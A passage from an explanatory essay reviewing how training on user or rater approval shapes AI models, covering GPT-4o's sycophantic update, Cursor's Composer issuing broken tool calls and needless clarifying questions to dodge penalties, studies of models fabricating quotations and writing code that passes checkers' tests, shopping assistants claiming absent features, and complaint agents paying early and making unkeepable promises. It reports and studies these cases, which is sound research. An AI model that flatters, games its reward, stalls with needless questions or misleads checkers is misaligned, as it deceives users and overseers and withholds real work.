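The candid reply leads by 3 points before the developer adds the users' ratings, and by only 0.6 afterwards. Memory then lets the model fit its praise to the person, which raises the users' rating of the flattering reply to 9 and gives that reply the higher total. Memory alone would have done no harm, because without the users' rating the totals would still be 8 for the candid reply and 5 for the flattering one. A developer who tested the two changes separately would have approved both. OpenAI describes a similar case, in which changes that looked beneficial individually may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

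Once the order flips, training can turn a narrow margin into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this formally, including for best-of-N, a simple method in which the model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If 5% of a model's replies are flattering and the reward model always ranks them first, users see flattery 5% of the time with one reply per question, 19% with four and 56% with sixteen. The paper defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, so a test built on that definition could miss GPT-4o's praise for a plan about which the user had expressed no belief.

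### What the evidence says about the ratings

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It says that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It reports no comparison with a model trained the same way but without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to measure the effect of the ratings alone. It is more cautious about memory, which it says worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams identified the cause, which was giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

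User ratings had shaped GPT-4o before April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the later account says the update introduced a reward based on that feedback. OpenAI may have used the feedback differently before the update, but it doesn't explain the difference between the accounts.

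A Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes another user signal. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. The test results and ratings show that OpenAI could raise users' approval without making the model much more capable. They don't prove that the model was flattering people, since clearer or friendlier writing also wins comparisons.

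*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the training of a commercial chatbot whose uses include romantic role-play and image generation. The team trained a model to predict users' thumbs-up clicks. Its predictions generally agreed with the team's main reward model about which chatbot version was better, but the team found the predictor unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them a good night, so the predictor rewarded flattery. Some uses attract far more positive ratings than others, so it could score a reply based on the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

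After a failed experiment, the team kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This limits the damage, because ranking can choose only among replies the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes. But ranking can still make a rare kind of reply common, as the best-of-N arithmetic shows.

### Why users approved the model before release and rejected it afterwards

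OpenAI's A/B test counted thumbs clicks, choices between paired replies and patterns of use. The new reward also came from thumbs clicks, and a model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The test therefore gave little independent evidence about the fault the training had introduced.

The offline tests could have provided that evidence, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The remaining check was the expert testers, whose judgement the model had not been trained to satisfy.

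User feedback was also part of the monitoring that revealed the problem after release. OpenAI does not say which signals convinced it, and the button ratings may have stayed favourable throughout. In its first account, OpenAI blames a focus on short-term feedback that ignored how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Each click rates one reply, so no single click records that a compliment may be pleasant once and tiresome the tenth time. After the release, people could also compare what the chatbot told them with what it told others. Someone who sees it praise a stranger's soggy cereal café learns that its praise for her own plan means little, which she could not have learned from her own conversation.

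After public complaints, OpenAI replaced a sycophantic model with an earlier version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also among those that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too "sycophant-y". The company didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. The first signs of trouble had come in March, when people emailed Altman and other leaders, not to complain but to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though OpenAI and some others say it is unclear how far the chatbot causes such crises. Some of the people most at risk may have been among the most satisfied, like the gullible Mateo in the previous section's therapy experiment.

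### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce small updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase. In its first account, it said it was changing its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

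The best-documented change is the sycophancy testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) says that the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The comparison is with the GPT-4o then in use, not the version withdrawn in April. The offline scores may overstate the improvement because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score, and a model can learn to avoid what a scorer recognises as flattery while keeping subtler forms. The card's section on sycophancy does not set a score above which OpenAI would delay a model's release.

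In October, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It has said less about how it uses ratings. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "changed how we use feedback" but gave no details. The Journal report that Low reposted adds only that OpenAI adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. The same OpenAI post, published in August, says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The sycophantic update had beaten its rivals on daily returns.

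The commercial pressure has continued. GPT-5 was less agreeable, and many users complained that it was cold. Some said they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said the company should, for example, be at the top of the LM Arena ranking.

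Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and 5.2, and now lets people choose a friendlier tone. This could satisfy those users without bringing sycophancy back, because a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. But simply counting objections would not have distinguished the complaints about GPT-5's coldness from the complaints about flattery in April, although they pushed OpenAI in opposite directions.

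### A coding model that learned not to act

Composer, Cursor's coding model, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on request. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, which simulate the computer well but the user poorly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor instead trains Composer on reactions from real users. The company releases a version, converts those reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

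Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues say it did this deliberately, but training could produce this behaviour without any planning by the model.

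Suppose on one kind of hard task the model makes a real attempt 99 times in 100 and a broken call once. The real attempts nearly all fail, and each round of training halves their odds relative to the broken call. After seven rounds the ratio has gone from 99:1 to 99:128, so more than half the responses are broken calls, although no broken call has earned a reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures, which gives a real attempt some chance of doing better than a broken call.

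Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which was harder to correct because asking is sometimes the right thing to do. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, an edit with probability q of being good earns 2q − 1 on average. Asking therefore earns more than editing whenever q is below 50%, even if the request is perfectly clear. Cursor does want questions about ambiguous requests, but Composer's reward didn't penalize needless ones, and the company says that editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

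Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate. It has not published the new formula. A small penalty for each question could correct the problem. With a penalty of 0.4, asking scores better than editing only when q is below 30%. The size of the penalty matters because it also applies to questions that a careful programmer would ask.

The thumbs predictor in *CharacterFlywheel* had the opposite bias. Its users seldom rated clarifying questions and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer instead, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. In both products users tended not to react to a question, so asking one hurts a system trained to win praise but helps one trained to avoid blame.

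Composer's questions reduced the number of decisions, the first quantity in the formula for justified complaints. Suppose the model would make 900 edits, 180 of them wrong. If it replaces the 300 riskiest with questions, and 120 of those would have been wrong, it makes 600 edits with 60 errors. Bad edits fall by two thirds and the error rate drops from 20% to 10%, although the model writes code no better than before. A random audit of its edits would confirm the improvement but miss the 180 good edits it no longer makes, which an audit of users' requests would count.

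Cursor's A/B test figures have the same weakness, since a model that avoided difficult edits would have a larger share of its edits kept and receive fewer annoyed messages. Cursor does not say whether it ran the test before or after correcting the reward. It also tracks the model's editing rate, which, unlike those figures, can show whether the model has become better at programming or only more cautious.

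Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users creates more opportunities for such tricks, but they argue that the tricks are harder to get away with, because people trying to finish real work are more likely to object to a trick than a benchmark is to penalize it. They say each attempt becomes, in effect, a bug report. This is plausible for a trick that leaves the user with broken code. But a needless question takes only a minute of the user's time, and in Composer's case users' reactions to such questions did not correct the model, so Cursor's staff had to.

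Cursor expects the feedback to change as its models take on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours to judge finished work, so their reactions will be rarer but clearer. A model that stopped early to ask something unnecessary would then waste an afternoon, which gives the user more reason to object. But a single mistake during a long task hardly affects the final reward. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore also trains the model on individual steps. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model towards what a teacher model would do after reading the reminder.

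## Wrong answers that human checkers accept, and a failed replication

Unlike the ChatGPT and Composer users, who responded to what pleased them or got in their way, paid checkers are asked to decide whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on checkers' verdicts makes models more accurate at question answering and programming. After training, the models were right about as often as before, but checkers approved more of their work and accepted many more of their mistakes.

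In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the experiment may explain much of this result. When they changed the set-up in one part of the experiment, the model became far more accurate instead. Carroll had also worked on the booking chatbot, and the three researchers don't doubt that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two studies suggest that a model trained this way learns to give correct answers where it can and to persuade people otherwise, though neither tested this directly.

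### The tasks, the training scores and the checkers

Wen and colleagues distinguish an answer's correctness, its approval by a human checker working under a time limit, and its training score, which is an automatic stand-in for approval. They measure how correctness and approval change as training raises the score.

In the question-answering task, the model answers a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers reduced the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picks one and writes an argument for it. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

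For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and a general one trained on the choices of LM Arena's visitors. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a third, so they watched how people check code. The checkers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program got full marks in training if it passed the two simplest of the problem's own tests. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with the checkers' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one checker's verdicts and another's (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the checkers' verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

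The models, Llama 2 for questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programs, each had seven billion parameters. Human checkers were involved only after training. The researchers recruited 35 native English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork to check answers to questions, with three minutes per answer and access to the full text. Ten students with Python experience checked the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Checkers earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and never judged the same question twice.

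### Where the extra approval went

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Checkers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

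The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Checkers' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programs. After training with the task-specific reward model, the checkers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

If correctness stayed exactly level, the other two columns show how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each extra approval of a wrong answer adds one wrong verdict, and each extra approval of a right answer removes one. Approvals of wrong answers must therefore have risen by half the sum of the increases in approval and in wrong verdicts. For programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so wrong programs account for nearly all of the rise in approval. With the task-specific reward model, approvals of wrong answers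 rose by 10.8 points and approvals of right answers fell by 4.8.

The checkers tried about as hard after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of checkers, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Checkers also became more confident in their mistakes. On questions, they marked more wrong answers as certainly correct, while on programs they mostly stopped at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

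A checker who rejects a wrong answer has noticed an error, so these figures give the share of errors noticed in the formula for justified complaints. With the task-specific reward model, that share fell from 59% to 35%. If customers behaved like these checkers, justified complaints would fall by about two fifths even if the model made as many mistakes as before.

### What the models learned to do

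Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The original model argued vaguely that publishers would have more to invest. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the text, with figures in billions for the benefit to the British economy, and a checker accepted its answer, citing the statistics. The trained model also picked out genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. It stopped contradicting itself, whereas contradictions had often exposed the original model's wrong answers. Its remaining reasoning errors were subtler, such as a false causal claim.

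The programming model learned to write programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. In one comparison, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the problem's own tests but failed the first test the checker wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the problem's tests but passed every test the checker wrote. The checkers' tests were not used in training, so the model's tendency to pass simple tests had carried over to new ones.

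The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named blocks that do one job each) and more tangled logic, so checkers relied on tests instead of following the code. Checkers often looked first for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, which would normally be an improvement, but here it removed a clue that a program was wrong for other reasons.

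Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors by reading the model's internal activity instead of its output. The method they used had scored 99.3% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code after a secret cue. It did little better than guessing on the programming model. A detector that catches deliberately planted deception may therefore miss misleading answers that a model has learned from an ordinary training score.

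### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna and colleagues originally planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They reran the question-answering part using the original code and the general reward model, and the training score rose while correctness fell slightly, as in the paper. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a higher score without doing the task better. But the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. Wen and colleagues had published the version from before this training without knowing that it already answered B 88.5% of the time.

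Chandna and colleagues then found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o could answer 95% and 92% of the questions from the full stories, so it was a fairly reliable judge.

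With so little of the story, the model had almost no room to improve. If it answered every answerable question correctly and tossed a coin for the rest, it would be right about 56% of the time. It started at about 52% and ended at about 50%. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o judged whether the shortened text settled each question "unambiguously", and a text that doesn't can still contain hints. Even so, if correctness had so little room to change, the small change shows little about training for approval.

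The reward model was given even less: the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. It therefore could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones, and an argument could earn a higher score only by sounding better. An appendix table in the original paper does list the reward model's inputs without a story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

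In their own version, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which has eight billion parameters. They also had it reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had to choose first and justify the choice afterwards. They rewrote the reward model's instructions too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training score rose, and the reward hacking disappeared. (An appendix on the training curves gives the rise as 36% to 70%.)

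They then went back to the cut stories and the reward model that doesn't see the story, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they had predicted. But reward hacking, which they define as a rising training score with falling correctness, did not return. The missing stories explain why the original model could not become accurate, but they don't by themselves explain why it got worse as its score rose. This doesn't fit the critique's opening summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information.

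The new instructions may be part of the explanation. They described an automatic check that marked each quotation as genuine or not, and told the reward model to distrust the ones that failed. With that information, it can penalise fabricated quotations even if it is never given the story. Chandna and colleagues did not test the changes of model and instructions separately. They had a small academic budget, and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

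### What the replication leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same fault, because it never received the story either. For programming, they examined the code and data but did not retrain a model. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems accounted for most of the effect, so the programming result is less in doubt than the others.

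They also didn't repeat the human study. They argue that a model must normally fool its reward model before it can learn to fool people, which makes their result relevant to human checkers but doesn't replace a test with them. A model that is right 72% of the time might still have learned to make its remaining errors more convincing, but the total number of undetected errors would probably fall. In the original experiment, about half the answers were wrong and checkers accepted about 70% of those, so they accepted roughly 35 wrong answers in every 100 answers. A model with 28 wrong answers in 100 would have fewer undetected errors even if checkers accepted every one.

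The disagreement is partly about what the experiment claimed to show. Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with earlier studies that deliberately induced misleading behaviour, and wrote that the behaviour in their study emerged from "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna and colleagues think that a developer who found such faults in a real training process would treat them as serious bugs. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, and regard the original experiment as weak evidence that feedback from hired raters has the same effect.

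The version of the critique on the LessWrong forum includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, which simulated imperfect supervision, and that they neither instructed nor trained the model to deceive. In their view, a training process doesn't deliberately elicit bad behaviour merely because its scoring can be exploited, since most scores in use can be. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. On the missing stories, they argue that people with limited time cannot check a long text either. They conclude that intentionality is "a spectrum" and stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. The version published in the 2026 blog track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) only summarises their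 position and includes no later reply.

The reply is convincing about intent. No one told the model to fool the checkers, and it fooled real people who had the whole text. The argument about realism is weaker. A checker with three minutes can't read 5,000 tokens properly but can search for a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. The judges in the earlier study that supplied the task-specific verdicts also lacked the story, but they had verified quotations and sometimes a debate between two sides. Without the story, the quotations or a debate, the reward model had worse information than the people it stood in for. If such reward models are rare in practice, the study overstates how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead, even though it shows that such training can.

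### Why a model that can be right may still persuade

The two question-answering results can be explained by the idea that a model learns to persuade when it can't learn to be correct. This idea also fits the earlier condition that a system suppresses complaints when doing so takes less effort than correcting errors. But it needs a qualification, because the programming model could have become more accurate and did not.

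A further experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this qualification. They trained the models on true correctness, for example by counting a program as right only if it passed all of its tests. Correctness rose in both tasks, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the original training scores. The models could therefore produce at least some correct answers. The original score for programs didn't favour correct ones, because a program that passed the two simplest tests earned full marks whether or not it passed the other 32 or so.

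A model may also have the correct information and an incentive not to report it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of seven and eight billion parameters as shopping assistants, optimizing for immediate user satisfaction. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature and could see only the prices. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information about the feature.

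The share of replies claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after it when the information was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the assistant had been told that the feature was absent. The first increase fits the idea that models bluff when they cannot be right, but in the second case the assistant had the correct answer. Giving it would have disappointed the customer, who couldn't check. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs with multiple-choice questions and concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the facts but had not confused it about them.

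They also report that training increased deception more when the truth was unknown. The difference is statistically significant but not large. The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold when the information was missing and 16-fold when the assistant knew the unwelcome truth. Measured as a ratio of percentages, the increase was greater when the assistant knew the truth. Lack of knowledge therefore matters less here than honesty earning a worse rating, as it did for the booking chatbot.

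A model can also learn accuracy first and persuasion later. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style maths problems. A weaker AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct and supplied the reward. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model in training began slightly below that. The trained model's accuracy on problems outside the training set rose to about 73%, then fell while its reward kept rising. Meanwhile, the judge became worse at telling the model's right solutions from its wrong ones.

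The same model reached about 77% accuracy when an answer key replaced the judge, so it had not run out of problems it could learn to solve when it turned to persuasion. More likely, after the easier gains, convincing the judge took less effort than solving the next problem. The judge was a machine, so we can infer little about human checkers from the exact turning point. But the peak makes the 72% in the corrected replication harder to interpret, because longer training might have taken that model past a peak as well. Without correct answers to compare with, a developer could not tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues kept accuracy close to its peak by adding an opponent that argued against each solution, but they had to limit the length of its criticisms because it otherwise won by being wordy.

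### An experiment that would test the explanation

The most direct test would vary separately what the model can know and what its rater can check. Chandna and colleagues restored both faults at once, so their comparison cannot tell which one matters more. A new experiment could use the same model, the same instructions and the same stories in four training runs:

| | Reward model receives the story | Reward model receives no story |
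|---|---|---|
| Model receives the full story | Expected: accuracy rises | Expected: accuracy rises if the model's knowledge decides, persuasion if the rater's does |
| Model receives a tenth of the story | Expected: persuasion if the model's knowledge decides, little change if the rater's does | Expected: persuasion rises |

The top right and bottom left conditions would separate the two explanations. The instructions should leave out the quotation check in all four runs, because the check would give the reward model another way to detect invented evidence. A fifth run, trained on true correctness, would show how much improvement was possible. Researchers should measure accuracy throughout training, because a single measurement at the end could miss a peak like the one Kenton and colleagues found.

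People would then have to check the answers, with the full story and three minutes for each answer, as in the original study. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that checkers accept, the researchers would need roughly 175 wrong answers from each model. That makes about 875 from the four trained models and the starting model. Adding an equal number of correct answers, so that checkers couldn't just reject everything, brings the total to 1,750 answers, or about 88 hours of checking. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours in all. The training would take about two weeks on the hardware that Chandna and colleagues had.

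Real products receive both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a further run should mix full and shortened stories. The main thing to measure would be how often checkers accept wrong answers to questions with full stories. If that rate rose too, the model would have learned to bluff on questions it couldn't answer and then done the same on questions it could, and a developer could not contain the problem by improving accuracy on the easy questions alone.

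## Customer service agents that settle complaints before understanding them

AI customer service agents handle complaints directly, and they can end a complaint without finding out what caused it. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models as complaint handlers using ServiceBench, a set of 2,500 simulated complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. The models often offered money before they knew what had gone wrong, and the models that customers agreed with most often did not always handle complaints best.

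### How the test works

The researchers started with public exchanges on X between customers and company accounts such as Delta's and Walmart's, and sorted them into 184 kinds of complaint. They used these to build cases, each with the customer's full story (about 290 words on average), the outcome she expects and the company's record. They then selected and edited the cases by hand.

An AI model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) plays the customer. It is given the whole story but reveals it gradually, in messages of at most 50 words, and its next message depends on the agent's last reply. Some customers say little unless the agent asks specific questions. The agent starts with only the category of the complaint, a short summary and the company's record, so it has to ask for the rest.

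The agent can offer a refund, compensation for a loss, or goodwill, which is a voucher or credit of up to $200 as an apology. It has instructions to ask questions when needed, offer goodwill only if the company was at fault or the customer was seriously affected, and start with the lowest reasonable amount.

The conversation ends when the simulated customer gets what she wanted, accepts the offer as fair or decides that continuing is pointless. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then reads the conversation and the customer's last private reasoning. It records agreement if she accepts how her complaint was handled and stops asking for more, and disengagement if she leaves because she finds the handling unacceptable or sees no progress. Accepting "a reasonable next step" counts as agreement, so a promise to investigate can be enough.

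GPT-5 separately scores the agent from 1 to 5 on three kinds of justice, a scheme taken from marketing research. Interactional justice covers how the agent treats the customer, such as whether it responds to this customer's concern or recites stock phrases. Procedural justice covers the process, including whether the agent explains what it knows, what it doesn't know and what will happen next. Distributive justice covers whether the remedy fits the harm. An agent loses no points for refusing an excessive demand. The quality score is the average of the three scores.

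### Agreement and quality

These are the results for retail complaints:

| Agent | Agreement | Quality | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 3.73 | $26.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 3.30 | $41.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 3.68 | $25.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 2.67 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 3.02 | $30.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 2.85 | $28.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 2.46 | $29.70 |

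A shop choosing between Qwen and DeepSeek by how often they reach agreement would pick Qwen, the worse complaint handler, and pay 63% more in goodwill. Similarly, Llama reaches agreement much more often than Gemini in all five industries but scores lower on quality.

Agreement is still a fair guide to quality across the whole field. In retail, the rankings by agreement and by quality have a correlation of about 0.86, and GPT-5 leads the seven agents on both, as it does in restaurants. In the other three industries, GPT-5 has the highest agreement but DeepSeek scores higher on quality, by 3.75 to 3.53 in ride-hailing and delivery. So agreement identifies the weakest agents but can mislead a company choosing between two good ones.

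Money doesn't explain all of the agreement. Llama offered the least goodwill in every industry, yet more than 70% of its customers agreed. Customers can also settle for an explanation or a promise, and the agreement figure doesn't show which of these they got.

### Paying before asking

Ng and colleagues broke each customer's story into separate facts and counted how many she had mentioned when the agent first offered goodwill. Qwen made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, after hearing roughly 19% of the facts. GPT-4o mini made its first offer that early in 63% of conversations. DeepSeek waited longer, with 31% of its first offers in the first reply and 48% in the second, but it had heard only 26% of the facts on average. The count leaves out what an agent could read in the summary and the company's record, so the agents knew somewhat more than these percentages indicate.

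In one hotel complaint, a guest's shower would not turn off, maintenance couldn't fix it, and she had to change rooms at one in the morning. She asked for an explanation and said an apology alone would not be enough. In its first reply, DeepSeek refunded the $169 for the night and added a $100 credit. She wrote back that the lost sleep had spoiled the main day of her trip and that she still didn't understand why maintenance couldn't stop the water. The agent told her where the refund and credit would go, promised a confirmation within 24 hours and said it was glad to have made things right. She thanked it and said she would have liked more explanation.

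Ng and colleagues call this premature goodwill commitment, and describe it as an easy way for the agent to close the complaint. Most of the models offered more for more severe complaints. GPT-5, for example, offered about $42 on average for mild complaints and $60 for severe ones. When a traveller whose lounge membership had turned out to be useless bargained with another agent, the agent raised its offer from $50 to $200 and then to $300, which was above its limit.

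### Information, guidance and training

When agents received the customer's full story at the start, all three justice scores improved. Goodwill also rose moderately, so the early offers may have been too low for some customers. An agent that has heard only a fifth of the story can overlook a missed connection or ruined holiday that would justify a larger payment.

Written procedures also helped, raising GPT-5's quality score from 3.45 to 3.92 and Qwen's from 2.98 to 3.40, with similar gains for DeepSeek and Llama. Examples of how staff had handled earlier complaints helped less, and all four models did worse with examples and procedures together than with procedures alone. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reconciling a particular case with a general rule. Although Qwen handled complaints better with procedures, it paid about as much as before ($75 against $71). Having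 a model criticise and rewrite its own replies lowered its scores.

Further training also changed the habit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on 5,125 hand-screened replies from conversations that had scored at least 3 on each kind of justice. They then trained it on 1,018 pairs of better and worse replies, chosen to target faults such as early payment. On complaints kept out of the training, its quality score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, above GPT-5's 3.44, while its average goodwill fell from $86 to $45. Agreement rose from 79% to 96%, although the model wasn't trained on it directly. The researchers used the same scale to help select the training examples and to measure the result, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences.

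### What a settled complaint can leave behind

ServiceBench treats each complaint in isolation, so it cannot show whether the same fault recurs. The hotel conversation suggests that a payment can leave the cause of a complaint in place, though this is an inference. Nobody in the conversation established why the shower wouldn't turn off, so the next guest in that room may have the same problem.

Suppose a billing fault overcharges 1,000 customers a month and 200 of them complain. An agent that settles 94% of complaints at about $42 each pays out roughly $7,900 a month and leaves 12 complaints open, so a manager who looks only at open complaints sees a minor problem. The 800 customers who didn't complain get no money, and the fault overcharges another 1,000 people the next month. If the first 200 complaints had led someone to find and fix the fault, the company would have prevented 11,000 overcharges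 over the next 11 months.

Paying quickly can be reasonable. A customer whose dinner arrived cold may prefer $10 now to answering questions about the delivery, and some failures have causes the company can't remove, such as a storm. A company can also pay first and investigate later, as long as the settled complaint still reaches someone who can investigate it. The danger is a score that stops counting a complaint once the customer accepts the payment. A reward based on checked facts, such as whether the charge is now correct, would still count it.

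ServiceBench gave its agents no access to company systems, so, like the booking chatbot, they could not correct the underlying error, but they could promise to. After a hotel reservation vanished from a website, GPT-5 told the customer it had opened an investigation and would report the cause within two business days. It could do neither, but the rules of the simulation treat an agent's promises as company commitments, and the customer agreed to wait. Before adopting such an agent, a company would need to check whether its promises are kept.

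### Simulated customers and AI judges

GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and the main judge. To see whether this mattered, Ng and colleagues had DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models rescore the same conversations. Every judge scored its own family of models higher than the other judges did, though GPT-5 did so least. All four still ranked GPT-5 first, DeepSeek second and Qwen third across industries. Qwen3-32B even rated DeepSeek's handling above its own, by 4.36 to 4.25. The gap between DeepSeek and Qwen ranged from 0.07 points with Llama as judge to 0.44 with DeepSeek. Which model ranks first is also uncertain, because DeepSeek came out slightly ahead of GPT-5 in the main results.

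Three people also scored 200 of the conversations. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79 to 0.83, about as strongly as their scores correlated with one another, and differed from theirs by roughly 0.4 points on average.

The simulated customers are harder to validate. People with at least two years' experience in service jobs rated their realism 4.12 out of 5, but a conversation can look realistic even if real customers would have turned down the same offer. When DeepSeek replaced GPT-5 as the simulated customer, Qwen dropped from third place to fifth and GPT-5's average goodwill fell from $53 to $36, but DeepSeek was still well ahead of Qwen.

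Ng and colleagues did not test human agents, who may also pay callers to get them off the phone. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more questions before paying.

### Counting the customers who never reach staff

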